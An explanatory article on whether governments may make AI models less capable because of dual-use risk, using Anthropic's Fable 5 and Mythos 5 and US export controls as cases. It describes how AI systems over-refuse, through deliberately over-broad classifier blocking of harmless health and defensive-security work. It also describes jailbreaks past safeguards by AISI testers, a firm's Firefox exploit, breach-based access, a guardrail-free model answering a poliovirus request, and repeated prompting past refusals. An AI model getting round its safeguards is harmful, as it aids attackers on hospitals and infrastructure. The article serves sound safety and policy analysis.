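# Whether governments may require AI models to be less capable because of dual-use risk

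## What the question is and the terms it uses

A dual-use product has both ordinary civilian uses and military, intelligence or mass-harm uses. General-purpose AI models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are now dual-use. The same model can draft a letter, summarise a file, find a way into a computer network and help with dangerous biology. The dispute is over whether a government worried about the last two uses may require the developer to make the model less capable for everybody, including customers who neither need nor want the dangerous abilities.

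A city health department might buy an AI model to summarise medical records for nurses to read before appointments. Given the source code of the hospital's records software, the same model can find a security flaw and write a program that exploits it. No work under the contract will ever need this ability. The question is whether the state may require the developer to reduce it, even if the city gets a worse product as a result.

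The city in this example is invented, but real cities make similar purchases. San Jose, California, spent more than $35,000 on 89 ChatGPT licences, according to NDTV's *Why A US Mayor Wants Thousands Of His Workers To Use ChatGPT*. City & State (2026) reported that New York's planning department used GPT models and Claude to group and summarise residents' comments from neighbourhood planning sessions. In Boston, about six in ten of the city workers who answered a 2025 survey had tried generative AI, and a quarter used it at work every week. Summarising was among the uses that interested them most, according to the City of Boston's *Ensuring the Responsible Public Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. All of these products can also do tasks other than summarising.

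A model's dangerous abilities grow out of its useful ones. For example, a model that can follow a program line by line can also notice where the program goes wrong. *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, attributes the model's skill at attacking software to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic wrote that a later model, Claude Opus 5, had no specific training for cyber tasks and that any skill it showed at them probably came from general improvement.

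The question became urgent in 2026. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks, and that Mythos Preview was the first to carry out all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. The company thought its biological abilities could significantly help someone building a weapon. Three days after the release, the US government ordered restrictions on the model.

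### The basic terms

The term "dual-use" describes an ability, and often the same ability serves both helpful and harmful purposes. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, explains that a model that finds software flaws can help hospitals and utilities patch their systems, and can also help an attacker shut the same hospitals down. In an older example from biology, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this case to show how hard it can be to tell beneficial research from harmful research. A model can be dual-use even when a particular request to it is not, as with the city's model and its request for a summary of a patient's file.

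Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model. Most commercial customers have only hosted access, which means they use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. With hosted access, the health department sends a file and receives a summary, and the developer can watch for misuse, change what the model will answer, or switch off the service.

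An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A health department could run such a model on its own machines, so patient files would never leave the building. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that users can also adapt these models to specialised work, such as medical note-taking. However, nobody can take the release back. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights keeps them, and the developer cannot make those people install a fix. A government can change the terms of a hosted model after launch, but with an open-weight model it has to act before release or accept that its rule will reach only some of the copies.

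A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help it could otherwise give. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, review patterns of use for signs of abuse, and run safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as risky. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful content and sometimes block harmless content. A harmless request that a safeguard blocks is called a false positive, and some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably innocent requests that the company blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through.

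A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. In Anthropic's account, a minor jailbreak unlocks only requests in the safety margin, which were very unlikely to do harm anyway. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which matters for any law that would require full resistance.

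### Four things a government might require

An official who wants a model to be less dangerous could be asking for any of four things, and people in the city would notice different effects from each.

The bluntest measure is to block the release. The developer cannot offer the model, either at all or until some condition is met, and the health department keeps using what it had before. The city loses little if the older model summarises records nearly as well, but if the department has already built its work around the new model when the order arrives, the summaries stop that day. A block also keeps the model from people who would have used it to repair software, so it partly undermines the security it is meant to protect.

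A government could instead impose an access limit, which leaves the product unchanged but restricts who may use it. Anthropic did this voluntarily with Mythos Preview. It declined to release the model generally and gave it to a dozen launch partners, itself included, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A municipal health department would not have been on that list, however harmless its purpose, because Anthropic chose organisations for their role in defending software. Other access limits are based on nationality, as in the US order of June 2026, and the department would then need to know the citizenship of everyone with a login.

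The government could instead require safeguards, which are filters that the developer puts around a model while its weights keep every ability they had. The clearest example is Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that Anthropic launched in June 2026 with the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that route requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cyber safeguards removed. The city would buy Fable 5 and see no difference for most of its files, since the company reported that the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

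That average makes the arrangement look better than it is for this customer, because a health department's work is close to what one of the filters blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it rewrote the biology classifier to interrupt users far less often on everyday health questions, including how to interpret lab results. In its own tests, the change cut biology-related hand-offs by about 85%. A clerk summarising blood tests in June, before the change, could well have received some summaries from the weaker model, with a notice of the switch.

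The last possibility is to remove the ability from the weights, wholly or in large part. A developer might filter the training data, or leave out the training that sharpens the skill. ITPro, a trade publication, quoted Anthropic as having tried to "differentially reduce" cyber abilities while training an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. With Opus 5, the company avoided direct training on offensive tasks. SecurityWeek reported that the model found vulnerabilities at a rate close to that of Mythos 5 but was considerably worse at turning them into working attacks. This is a partial removal at best, and it suggests that the ability to find vulnerabilities, which is closer to ordinary programming, is harder to remove than the ability to exploit them.

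For the city, removal would mean no blocked requests and no notices, but the model might become somewhat worse at neighbouring tasks. Summarising records is very different from writing exploits and might not suffer, though the city's own programmers would have more reason to worry if they used the same model. Removal also gives better protection if the weights are stolen, because a thief would have to train the missing skill into the model, whereas a model protected only by classifiers has its full ability as soon as someone runs it without them.

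A capability limit is a rule or measure that reduces what a product can do, whoever is using it. Removing an ability and applying a safeguard to every customer are both capability limits. Such a limit can be combined with trusted access, which gives vetted users a version with fewer safeguards while everyone else keeps the limited one. By October 2026 Anthropic was running a trusted access programme for security professionals in three tiers, so a city's network security team could apply for more capability than its records office has. Trusted access weakens the objection that capability limits treat everyone alike, but it shifts the burden to those who have to apply, and someone must decide who deserves trust.

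### Three questions that people often run together

Whichever of these a government chooses, people can object that the government has no legal power to do it, that it will not make anyone safer, or that it burdens harmless users too much. One of these objections can be right about a limit when another is wrong, and evidence that settles one is mostly useless for settling the others.

Legal power depends on statutes, constitutions and court decisions, and it varies greatly with which of the four requirements is at stake. A law that lets an agency license exports may not let it control domestic sales. The power to hold back a release may not include the power to dictate how the developer trains its next model. Even when the evidence of danger is excellent, the legal power to act on it may be missing or unclear. The Brennan Center raised this problem about a separate US executive order of June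 2026, which set up voluntary government testing of advanced models for up to 30 days before release. It was unclear what would happen if officials and the developer still disagreed after 30 days. Because the process was voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead with the release.

Whether a limit reduces danger is an empirical question, and it should be measured by marginal risk, the harm a product adds beyond what people could do with existing alternatives. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, weakening the city's model achieves little. The best measurement of those alternatives comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared leading open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights stay private. The strongest open-weight model, GLM-5.2,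 performed as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released about four months earlier, and as well on long simulated attacks as one released just under seven months earlier. The safeguards AISI tested did little to hinder the testers. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, and the testers responded by repeating the request.

On those figures, a limit on hosted models alone gives defenders some months. That time could be very valuable if they use it for patching, but it is a weak case for a permanent rule. AISI does not claim that open-weight models will match, on the same schedule, the sharp jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so the gap could widen. Marginal risk can also mislead regulators who look at one release at a time, because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a series of small increases, each acceptable by itself,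 can add up to a large one.

A city that wants a model only for summaries has a good argument that a limit would make the model less useful to it. People often offer the city's harmless purpose as evidence that the model isn't dangerous, but the limit is aimed at other people who can buy the same model. It is just as common to treat a model's danger as settling whether a government may limit it. If a model could help someone shut down a hospital, that is a reason to want a limit, but it doesn't give an agency the power to impose one or determine how much capability the hospital should lose in its own use of the model.

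That last matter, the loss to harmless users, requires a value judgement as well as a count. The count is difficult because they lose different amounts. The records clerk loses a little quality on a few files. A biologist developing a drug loses more. Even after the August change, Fable 5 passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that it was not yet usable for professional biology research. At Fable 5's launch, the hospital's security staff could not use it to search their own software for flaws, because the classifiers blocked that work along with the attacks it resembles. Unless those staff get trusted access, the limit that protects the patient records from an attacker also makes it harder for the hospital to protect them.

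## Reasons for limiting the product instead of the user

A government that wants to keep a dangerous ability away from attackers can restrict sales based on the buyer, stated use or destination, or it can limit the item itself. Licensing officers usually consider the first three together, and they can approve a sale to one customer while refusing it to another. A limit on the item applies to every customer. The main argument for limiting AI models this way is that no one can learn much about the people who use them.

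### Four points of control

A rule about buyers works only if the regulator knows who the customer is, who owns it and who else will get to use the product. This can be difficult even when the customers are famous companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that both developers had confirmed supplying advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which exposed a gap in US export controls.

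A rule about use depends on knowing what the customer will do after the sale. An inspector can visit a factory and see what a machine tool is making, but a customer can use an AI model for something different with every request. A city health department's contract may cover only medical summaries, but a clerk there can still ask for anything the model will answer.

A rule about destinations requires the regulator to know where users are and, if the rule depends on nationality, what passports they hold. The US order of 12 June 2026, for example, required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Almost at once, this rule about users became, in effect, a restriction on the product. S&P Global (2026) reported that the company switched off both models for everybody because it was so difficult to tell US users from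 foreign ones at scale. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote that the order amounted to a blanket ban.

A regulator that limits a model does not need to know anything about its customers, but it must know what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and whether people can already get the same help elsewhere. A government laboratory can test one model, while nobody can interview the hundreds of millions of people who, by Anthropic's count, had access to Fable 5. A mistaken test result, however, affects all of those people at once. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July 2026 that the June order followed from an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. Security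 leaders had already disputed that assessment in an open letter reported by SC Media, where they described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### The argument for limiting the product

The argument for a limit that applies whatever the buyer needs has five premises:

1. One model serves everyone, so harmless and dangerous customers get the same abilities.
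2. Neither the developer nor the state can check users' stated purposes at scale.
3. Safeguards can fail.
4. People can steal the weights or pass them on.
5. A single failure can do very large harm.

If all five are true, the government cannot rely on sorting users and has a reason to reduce what the model can do for everybody. How far each is true depends on how the developer supplies the model.

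Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file, but the developer of a hosted model can offer different abilities to different customers. Besides Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic planned a third version of the same model for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Only the filters differed between the versions. The company said that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 when no filter intervened.

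A user's purpose is hard to check because requests seldom reveal it. A hospital technician confirming that a patch works may write the same words as an attacker checking whether the flaw is still open. The developer of a hosted model can at least monitor what users do instead of trusting what they say. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Monitoring reduces this problem, but the developer may notice a pattern only after the model has given some harmful answers.

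Trusted access makes it much easier to check users, since the developer vets a limited number of organisations, but it can still fail. In April 2026 outsiders used information from a data breach to access the restricted Mythos model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). With open weights, nobody has to state a purpose.

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, defended the June order in a post that *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026) reproduces. He described Fable as "Mythos with guardrails" and argued that if the guardrails failed, the wrong people would have Mythos. Anthropic does not expect to stop every jailbreak, but it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on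 Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

Those results suggest that failure is uncommon but still possible. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip policy at the State Department and the White House, told Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, that models had become harder to jailbreak over the previous year or two. He thought developers could get the risk very low, though perhaps never to zero. Anthropic objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, the industry would essentially have to stop releasing models.

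Safeguards on open-weight models are almost certain to fail. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts that removing them sometimes takes only minutes. He describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told a Chinese model without its guardrails that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. MacCarthy still wants developers to install safeguards, because people can also remove them from closed models and nobody takes that as a reason to leave them out.

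If safeguards fail often enough to justify a limit on the model, a law that requires safeguards leaves much of the danger in place. Frequent failure is a better argument for removing the ability from the weights, or for blocking the release, than for mandating safeguards.

Theft matters most for hosted models, because the developer of an open-weight model has already given the weights away. A rival can also copy much of a hosted model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. After finding large-scale attempts to distill Claude, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 to detect them. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House acted in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the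 jailbreak. None of these reports describes stolen weights. They are better evidence of leaked access than of theft, and a developer can close a leaked account.

The scale of possible harm is one reason to limit the model itself. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In biology, Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies that could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task.

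US officials have mostly spoken about infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said in an interview that the June restrictions were a way to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). A week before the order, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had said that companies were responsible for the "weaponization potential" of their models. He thought a government examination before release could find weaknesses in systems such as electricity grids and public hospitals (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

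Critics accept that such attacks could be very damaging, but they doubt that one more model adds much risk. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who organised the open letter, said that models had crossed the important threshold in 2025, when several became better than people at finding bugs. This objection is stronger for finding bugs than for exploiting them, since Stamos himself said that Mythos stood out at writing working exploits.

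The argument is therefore strongest against releasing the weights of a model with very dangerous abilities, because everyone gets the same file, its safeguards are easy to remove, and nobody can recall it. It gives some support to limits on hosted models for the general public, but little to limits on trusted access, where the developer can check customers and cut them off. McGuire could not see how the government could permit an open-weight Mythos if the June order was taken at face value.

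US practice has not followed that logic. MacCarthy notes that the administration's voluntary review of new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. He wants the review to cover them and the government to ban any that fail. The AI reporter Tony Peng has objected that such a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the files. MacCarthy answers that people make the same objection to gun control, and that most users get weights from a hosting site or run them on rented servers, both of which US law can reach. That is a good answer for ordinary companies and casual criminals, but a much weaker one for a foreign state with its own data centres. MacCarthy accepts that the US would need international cooperation, particularly with China.

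### The argument from legitimate need

Opponents of product limits argue from how export licensing normally works. Officials consider who will receive an item and what they will do with it, so a hospital and a foreign army can get different answers about the same equipment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reason for the June order also concerned particular users. His letter to Anthropic mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet the order covered foreign nationals everywhere and, as McGuire pointed out, cut off Canadians.

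They also argue that a harmless contract adds no danger. No attacker gains anything when a city buys summaries of medical records, for example. This is true, but a health department that will never write an exploit loses nothing if its model cannot write one. The city has reason to complain only if the limit also makes the summaries worse, or interferes with other work it wants done.

The opposing case depends heavily on whether a developer can remove a dangerous ability without weakening useful ones. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, argued in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that developers cannot. Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it and write a test that confirms the fix, and she thought that any attempt to remove what the June order objected to would make the model worse at this work. Stamos similarly argued that any model that writes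 code has to understand code security to find the flaws in its own work.

Moussouris had seen a broad rule cause this problem before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which member countries coordinate their export controls, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording also covered people who reported vulnerabilities or responded to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive work.

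These are good reasons to expect a limit to do some damage, but the amount may depend on the limit. Stamos distinguished between finding individual flaws, which Anthropic allowed Fable to do, and searching an enormous body of code for hours before assembling a full attack. Anthropic's Opus 5 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which also suggests that the two skills are partly separate. A limit on assembling attacks would probably hinder defenders less than a limit on finding flaws.

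Supporters of limits reply that even if a particular contract is harmless, the danger comes from the product being on the market and hardly depends on any one contract. A developer that sells a model to the city on its standard terms also sells it on those terms to people it knows nothing about. If buyers could avoid the limit by claiming good intentions, anyone willing to lie about their intentions could avoid it too.

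The reply works well for a mass-market product, but it is less convincing when the developer can supply a customer separately, through accounts it has vetted and can monitor, because that customer's version is not on the open market. The reply also applies to every comparable product, so limiting only one company's model would not be enough.

### Comparisons with hazardous materials

Governments already restrict some products even for buyers with a legitimate need. The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148 on explosives precursors bars shops from selling members of the public hydrogen peroxide above a concentration of 12%. Someone who wants a stronger solution to bleach timber needs a licence, which only some member states issue. Businesses can buy stronger solutions after showing identification and explaining what they will use them for.

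US rules on dangerous pathogens work similarly. A laboratory that wants to keep the anthrax bacterium must register with the government, and its staff must pass a security check, even if they work on vaccines. The rules exempt the weakened Sterne strain, which veterinarians use to vaccinate livestock. Both sets of rules leave a weaker product in general use and reserve the stronger one for people the authorities have vetted. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 follow the same pattern, so the idea that an innocent customer may have to accept the weaker version is not new.

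The comparison is less helpful for setting the limit. A shopkeeper can read the concentration of peroxide on the label, and a 12% solution still works as a disinfectant. No single number measures a model's skill at attacking software, and a developer cannot reduce that skill without some risk to the model's ordinary programming ability. Defence also differs, because a hospital does not need explosives to protect itself from a bomb, but its security staff do need to find the software flaws that an attacker would find.

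A shop also cannot see what happens to a bottle of peroxide after the customer leaves, while the developer of a hosted model can see every request and close the account. The comparison therefore exaggerates the need to limit hosted models themselves. It understates the problem with open weights, because a file can be copied indefinitely, while a bottle eventually runs out. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* describes AI as "less like uranium and more like malware" and recommends controls at the places where people reach and abuse it, such as cloud services and identity systems. Those controls suit hosted models, but they miss anyone who runs downloaded weights on a private machine.

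In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) reject the uranium comparison for another reason. They think that cutting off a deployed model, a service that hundreds of millions of people depend on, prompts foreign customers to look for alternatives, many of them Chinese and open-weight. This is a strong objection to withdrawing a model without warning, but it applies less to a limit that the developer sets before release, when nobody has built on the model yet.

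### Export controls as pressure on developers

In October 2026 The Information, a technology news site, asked Michael whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were. This reason for controls has less to do with the product or its users. Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that he cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. Michael was by then also a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, responsible for the government's relationship with the developers. By his account, Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model.

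Kessler had hinted at something similar in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could make the next developer submit its model for voluntary review. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

The five premises do not justify a threat of this kind, though it may well make companies cooperate, and a government facing an urgent flaw has good reason to want cooperation quickly. The premises concern what a model can do, so a limit based on them should apply equally to any rival model with the same abilities and should end once the danger has passed. A limit used to pressure a company can end as soon as the company complies, regardless of what the model can still do, and can spare a more cooperative company whose model is just as dangerous.

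Several critics of the June order object mainly to this discretion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). Stamos compared the order with the grounding of a Boeing plane. When the US aviation regulator grounds one, Boeing knows why and what it has to fix, whereas Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a statutory review agency that would examine every developer's models by the same process and choose a remedy proportionate to the problem.

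These objections are not to product limits in general. Anthropic disputed the June order but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had endorsed binding tests before release, modeled on those of the US Food and Drug Administration, in an essay that Graylin and Rosenwasser discuss. Drug approval is a rule about the product, and it can keep a medicine from a patient who would have benefited.

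An earlier proposal, from the months after the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, would also start with the product. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* opposed blanket export controls on open models and recommended judging the danger of each model separately. Most models would stay open to everyone, but one that could help design biological weapons might go only to vetted researchers. The regulator would need to know about users only when a model was dangerous.

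## How an AI model is made less capable

A developer can limit a model's dangerous ability at any stage from choosing the training data to answering a customer's request. Early measures affect whether the ability forms at all, while later ones leave it in the weights and are meant to keep people from using it.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Before pretraining, the developer can filter out documents on a dangerous subject. If the filter catches enough of them, the model never learns the material, so an attacker who obtains the weights can't extract it.

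*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering on biology. The filter checked every document against a list of terms that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on subjects close to bioweapons. Any document containing at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which labelled the text as either risky or ordinary biology. More than 91% of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

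The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They trained one on all the data and the others on filtered versions. The strictest filter removed every document the word list flagged, about one in twelve.

To test what the models had learned, the team used a public exam of harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge relevant to bioweapons. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the team removed questions that other models could guess. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the answers side by side, and the filtered models did about as well as chance on that version.

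The researchers found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology, including general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. A health department would also want to know whether the model had become worse at reading medical records, since dropping one document in twelve because of its biological vocabulary could plausibly have that effect. The researchers warn that so much filtering may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

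O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of text. Anyone who holds the weights can do it. Earlier safeguards on open-weight models usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on the kind of text the filter had removed, an attack that took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much computing, but they think good training material would be harder for an attacker to get, since the exam and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That cost would deter an amateur much more than a state weapons programme.

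Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. When the team put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A model with a search tool could therefore find information it had never learned, although the researchers point out that the person using it could find that information too.

It is unclear how far these results extend to the models governments worry about. The test models handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers also suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Skill at attacking software probably falls in between. Particular exploit techniques appear in particular documents, but much of the rest is ordinary programming, which no developer will filter out.

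### Weakening one ability during training

After pretraining, developers train a model on tasks such as fixing programs and reward it for succeeding. They can leave offensive security tasks out of this training, or try to reduce the model's skill at them. Anthropic tried both in 2026, and the results are the best evidence so far on commercial models.

Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber skill of Claude Opus 4.7, released the week after Mythos Preview. It described this only as an experiment and did not give the method or the size of any reduction in its announcement. The model still had considerable ability. In a later test, an automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short offensive tasks with the model's safeguards switched on, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that a model of this level could usually do,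 so the figure does not measure the model's overall cyber skill.

The effort did not obviously make the model less useful to ordinary users, since Opus 4.7 was better than its predecessor at software engineering. But without a version of the same model that kept its full cyber training, nobody outside the company can tell what the experiment removed or whether it weakened other abilities.

Anthropic avoided training the next two Opus models, 4.8 and 5, on cyber tasks. The table gives Anthropic's scores for Opus 4.8 and for Mythos 5 without its safeguards.

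| Task | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 78.1% | 83.8% |
| Find a way to crash a fully patched program | 61.5% | 80.0% |
| Gain the power to write to that program's memory, or better | 18.2% | 32.4% |
| Turn known Firefox crashes into a working exploit | 8.8% | 88.4% |

Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 perform similarly at reproducing a flaw, but Mythos 5 is far better at exploiting one. In the Firefox test, which left out some of the browser's defences, Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but failed to finish the attack. Because Mythos 5 is also the stronger model in general, the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from leaving out cyber training.

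Opus 5 makes a better comparison because it nearly matches Fable 5 at harmless work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* puts it within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on a test of everyday coding. Quartz (2026) reported that Opus 5 found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of attempts, against 80% for Mythos 5, but produced full working exploits for only 4 targets, while Mythos 5 did so for 13. A model can evidently be excellent at programming and still lag at writing exploits, but it seems much harder to make such a model poor at finding vulnerabilities.

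A model's cyber skills can improve even if its developer leaves out cyber training. Opus 5 was substantially better than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks, even though the company had avoided teaching them, because it was more capable overall. A law that banned offensive cyber training might therefore slow these gains for a model generation or two without stopping them.

### Unlearning and refusal training

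Developers apply unlearning to a finished model. They collect one set of text on the dangerous subject and another on what the model should retain, then adjust the weights until the model does badly on the first and behaves normally on the second. Unlearning appeals to regulators because developers could, in principle, use it on a model already on sale.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with ones that had undergone circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles the internal signals that dangerous text sets off. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering under ordinary questioning, and its effects on general abilities were similarly small. The team then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text unrelated to bioweapons. The filtered models' scores on the biology exam did not change, but the circuit-broken models quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge.

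That is a serious weakness, because the attacker needed no dangerous material. A city that adapted such a model to its own paperwork might undo the protection by accident. The result also suggests that the knowledge had remained in the weights. This fits an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues, quoted in the paper, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leaves the ability itself mostly intact.

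Other unlearning methods have not done much better. In tests that O'Brien and colleagues review, a technique designed to resist tampering was still weak against fine-tuning, and it made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. When they mixed false biology into the training data, the filtered models sometimes scored higher on the dangerous material. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

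Refusal training makes a model less likely to use a dangerous ability but leaves the ability in place. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses similar requests on its own. A jailbreak can bypass this training, and anyone with the weights can remove it with further training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it.

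Harmless users lose very little. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without its classifiers, the model refused 0.03% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects. On plainly harmful requests across the same 16 policy areas, it avoided helping about 97% of the time. A 3% failure rate would be tolerable for many kinds of misuse, but an attacker can ask a hundred times, so developers add further safeguards for the most dangerous subjects.

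### Classifiers and the safety margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so they differ only in what happens while the model is running. For cybersecurity, Fable 5's first check is a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity during a conversation. The probe takes little enough compute to run on all traffic. It passes suspicious conversations to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation.

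Anthropic trained this system on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testing tools generated. The company gave extra weight to tasks in which the model takes many steps on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

In one demanding test, the model had to exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average, so the model could do a good deal of work before it was blocked. In another test, an automated attacker completed 57% of its short offensive tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

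Human experts did better. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack from the model, but they couldn't reliably get a whole attack. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, took five days to adapt one of its methods to the final safeguards, and then used it to exploit a Firefox flaw.

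Anthropic says the 1,000 hours of outside effort in the bug bounty were spent attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about Fable 5 than they sound. The private contest on Fable 5 itself drew 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded. However, entrants could not fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block, and a real attacker might do both.

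Anthropic uses a safety margin because classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, so that a request had to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic considers the bypass reported in June 2026 a minor jailbreak that reached only into the margin. The classifier it added afterwards flags harmless coding requests more often.

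Anthropic deliberately accepted many of Fable 5's false positives for the sake of safety. It acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". According to The Hacker News (2026), the cyber classifier covered offensive work in general, including scouting a network and moving from one machine to another. A hospital's security team does both when it tests its own defences.

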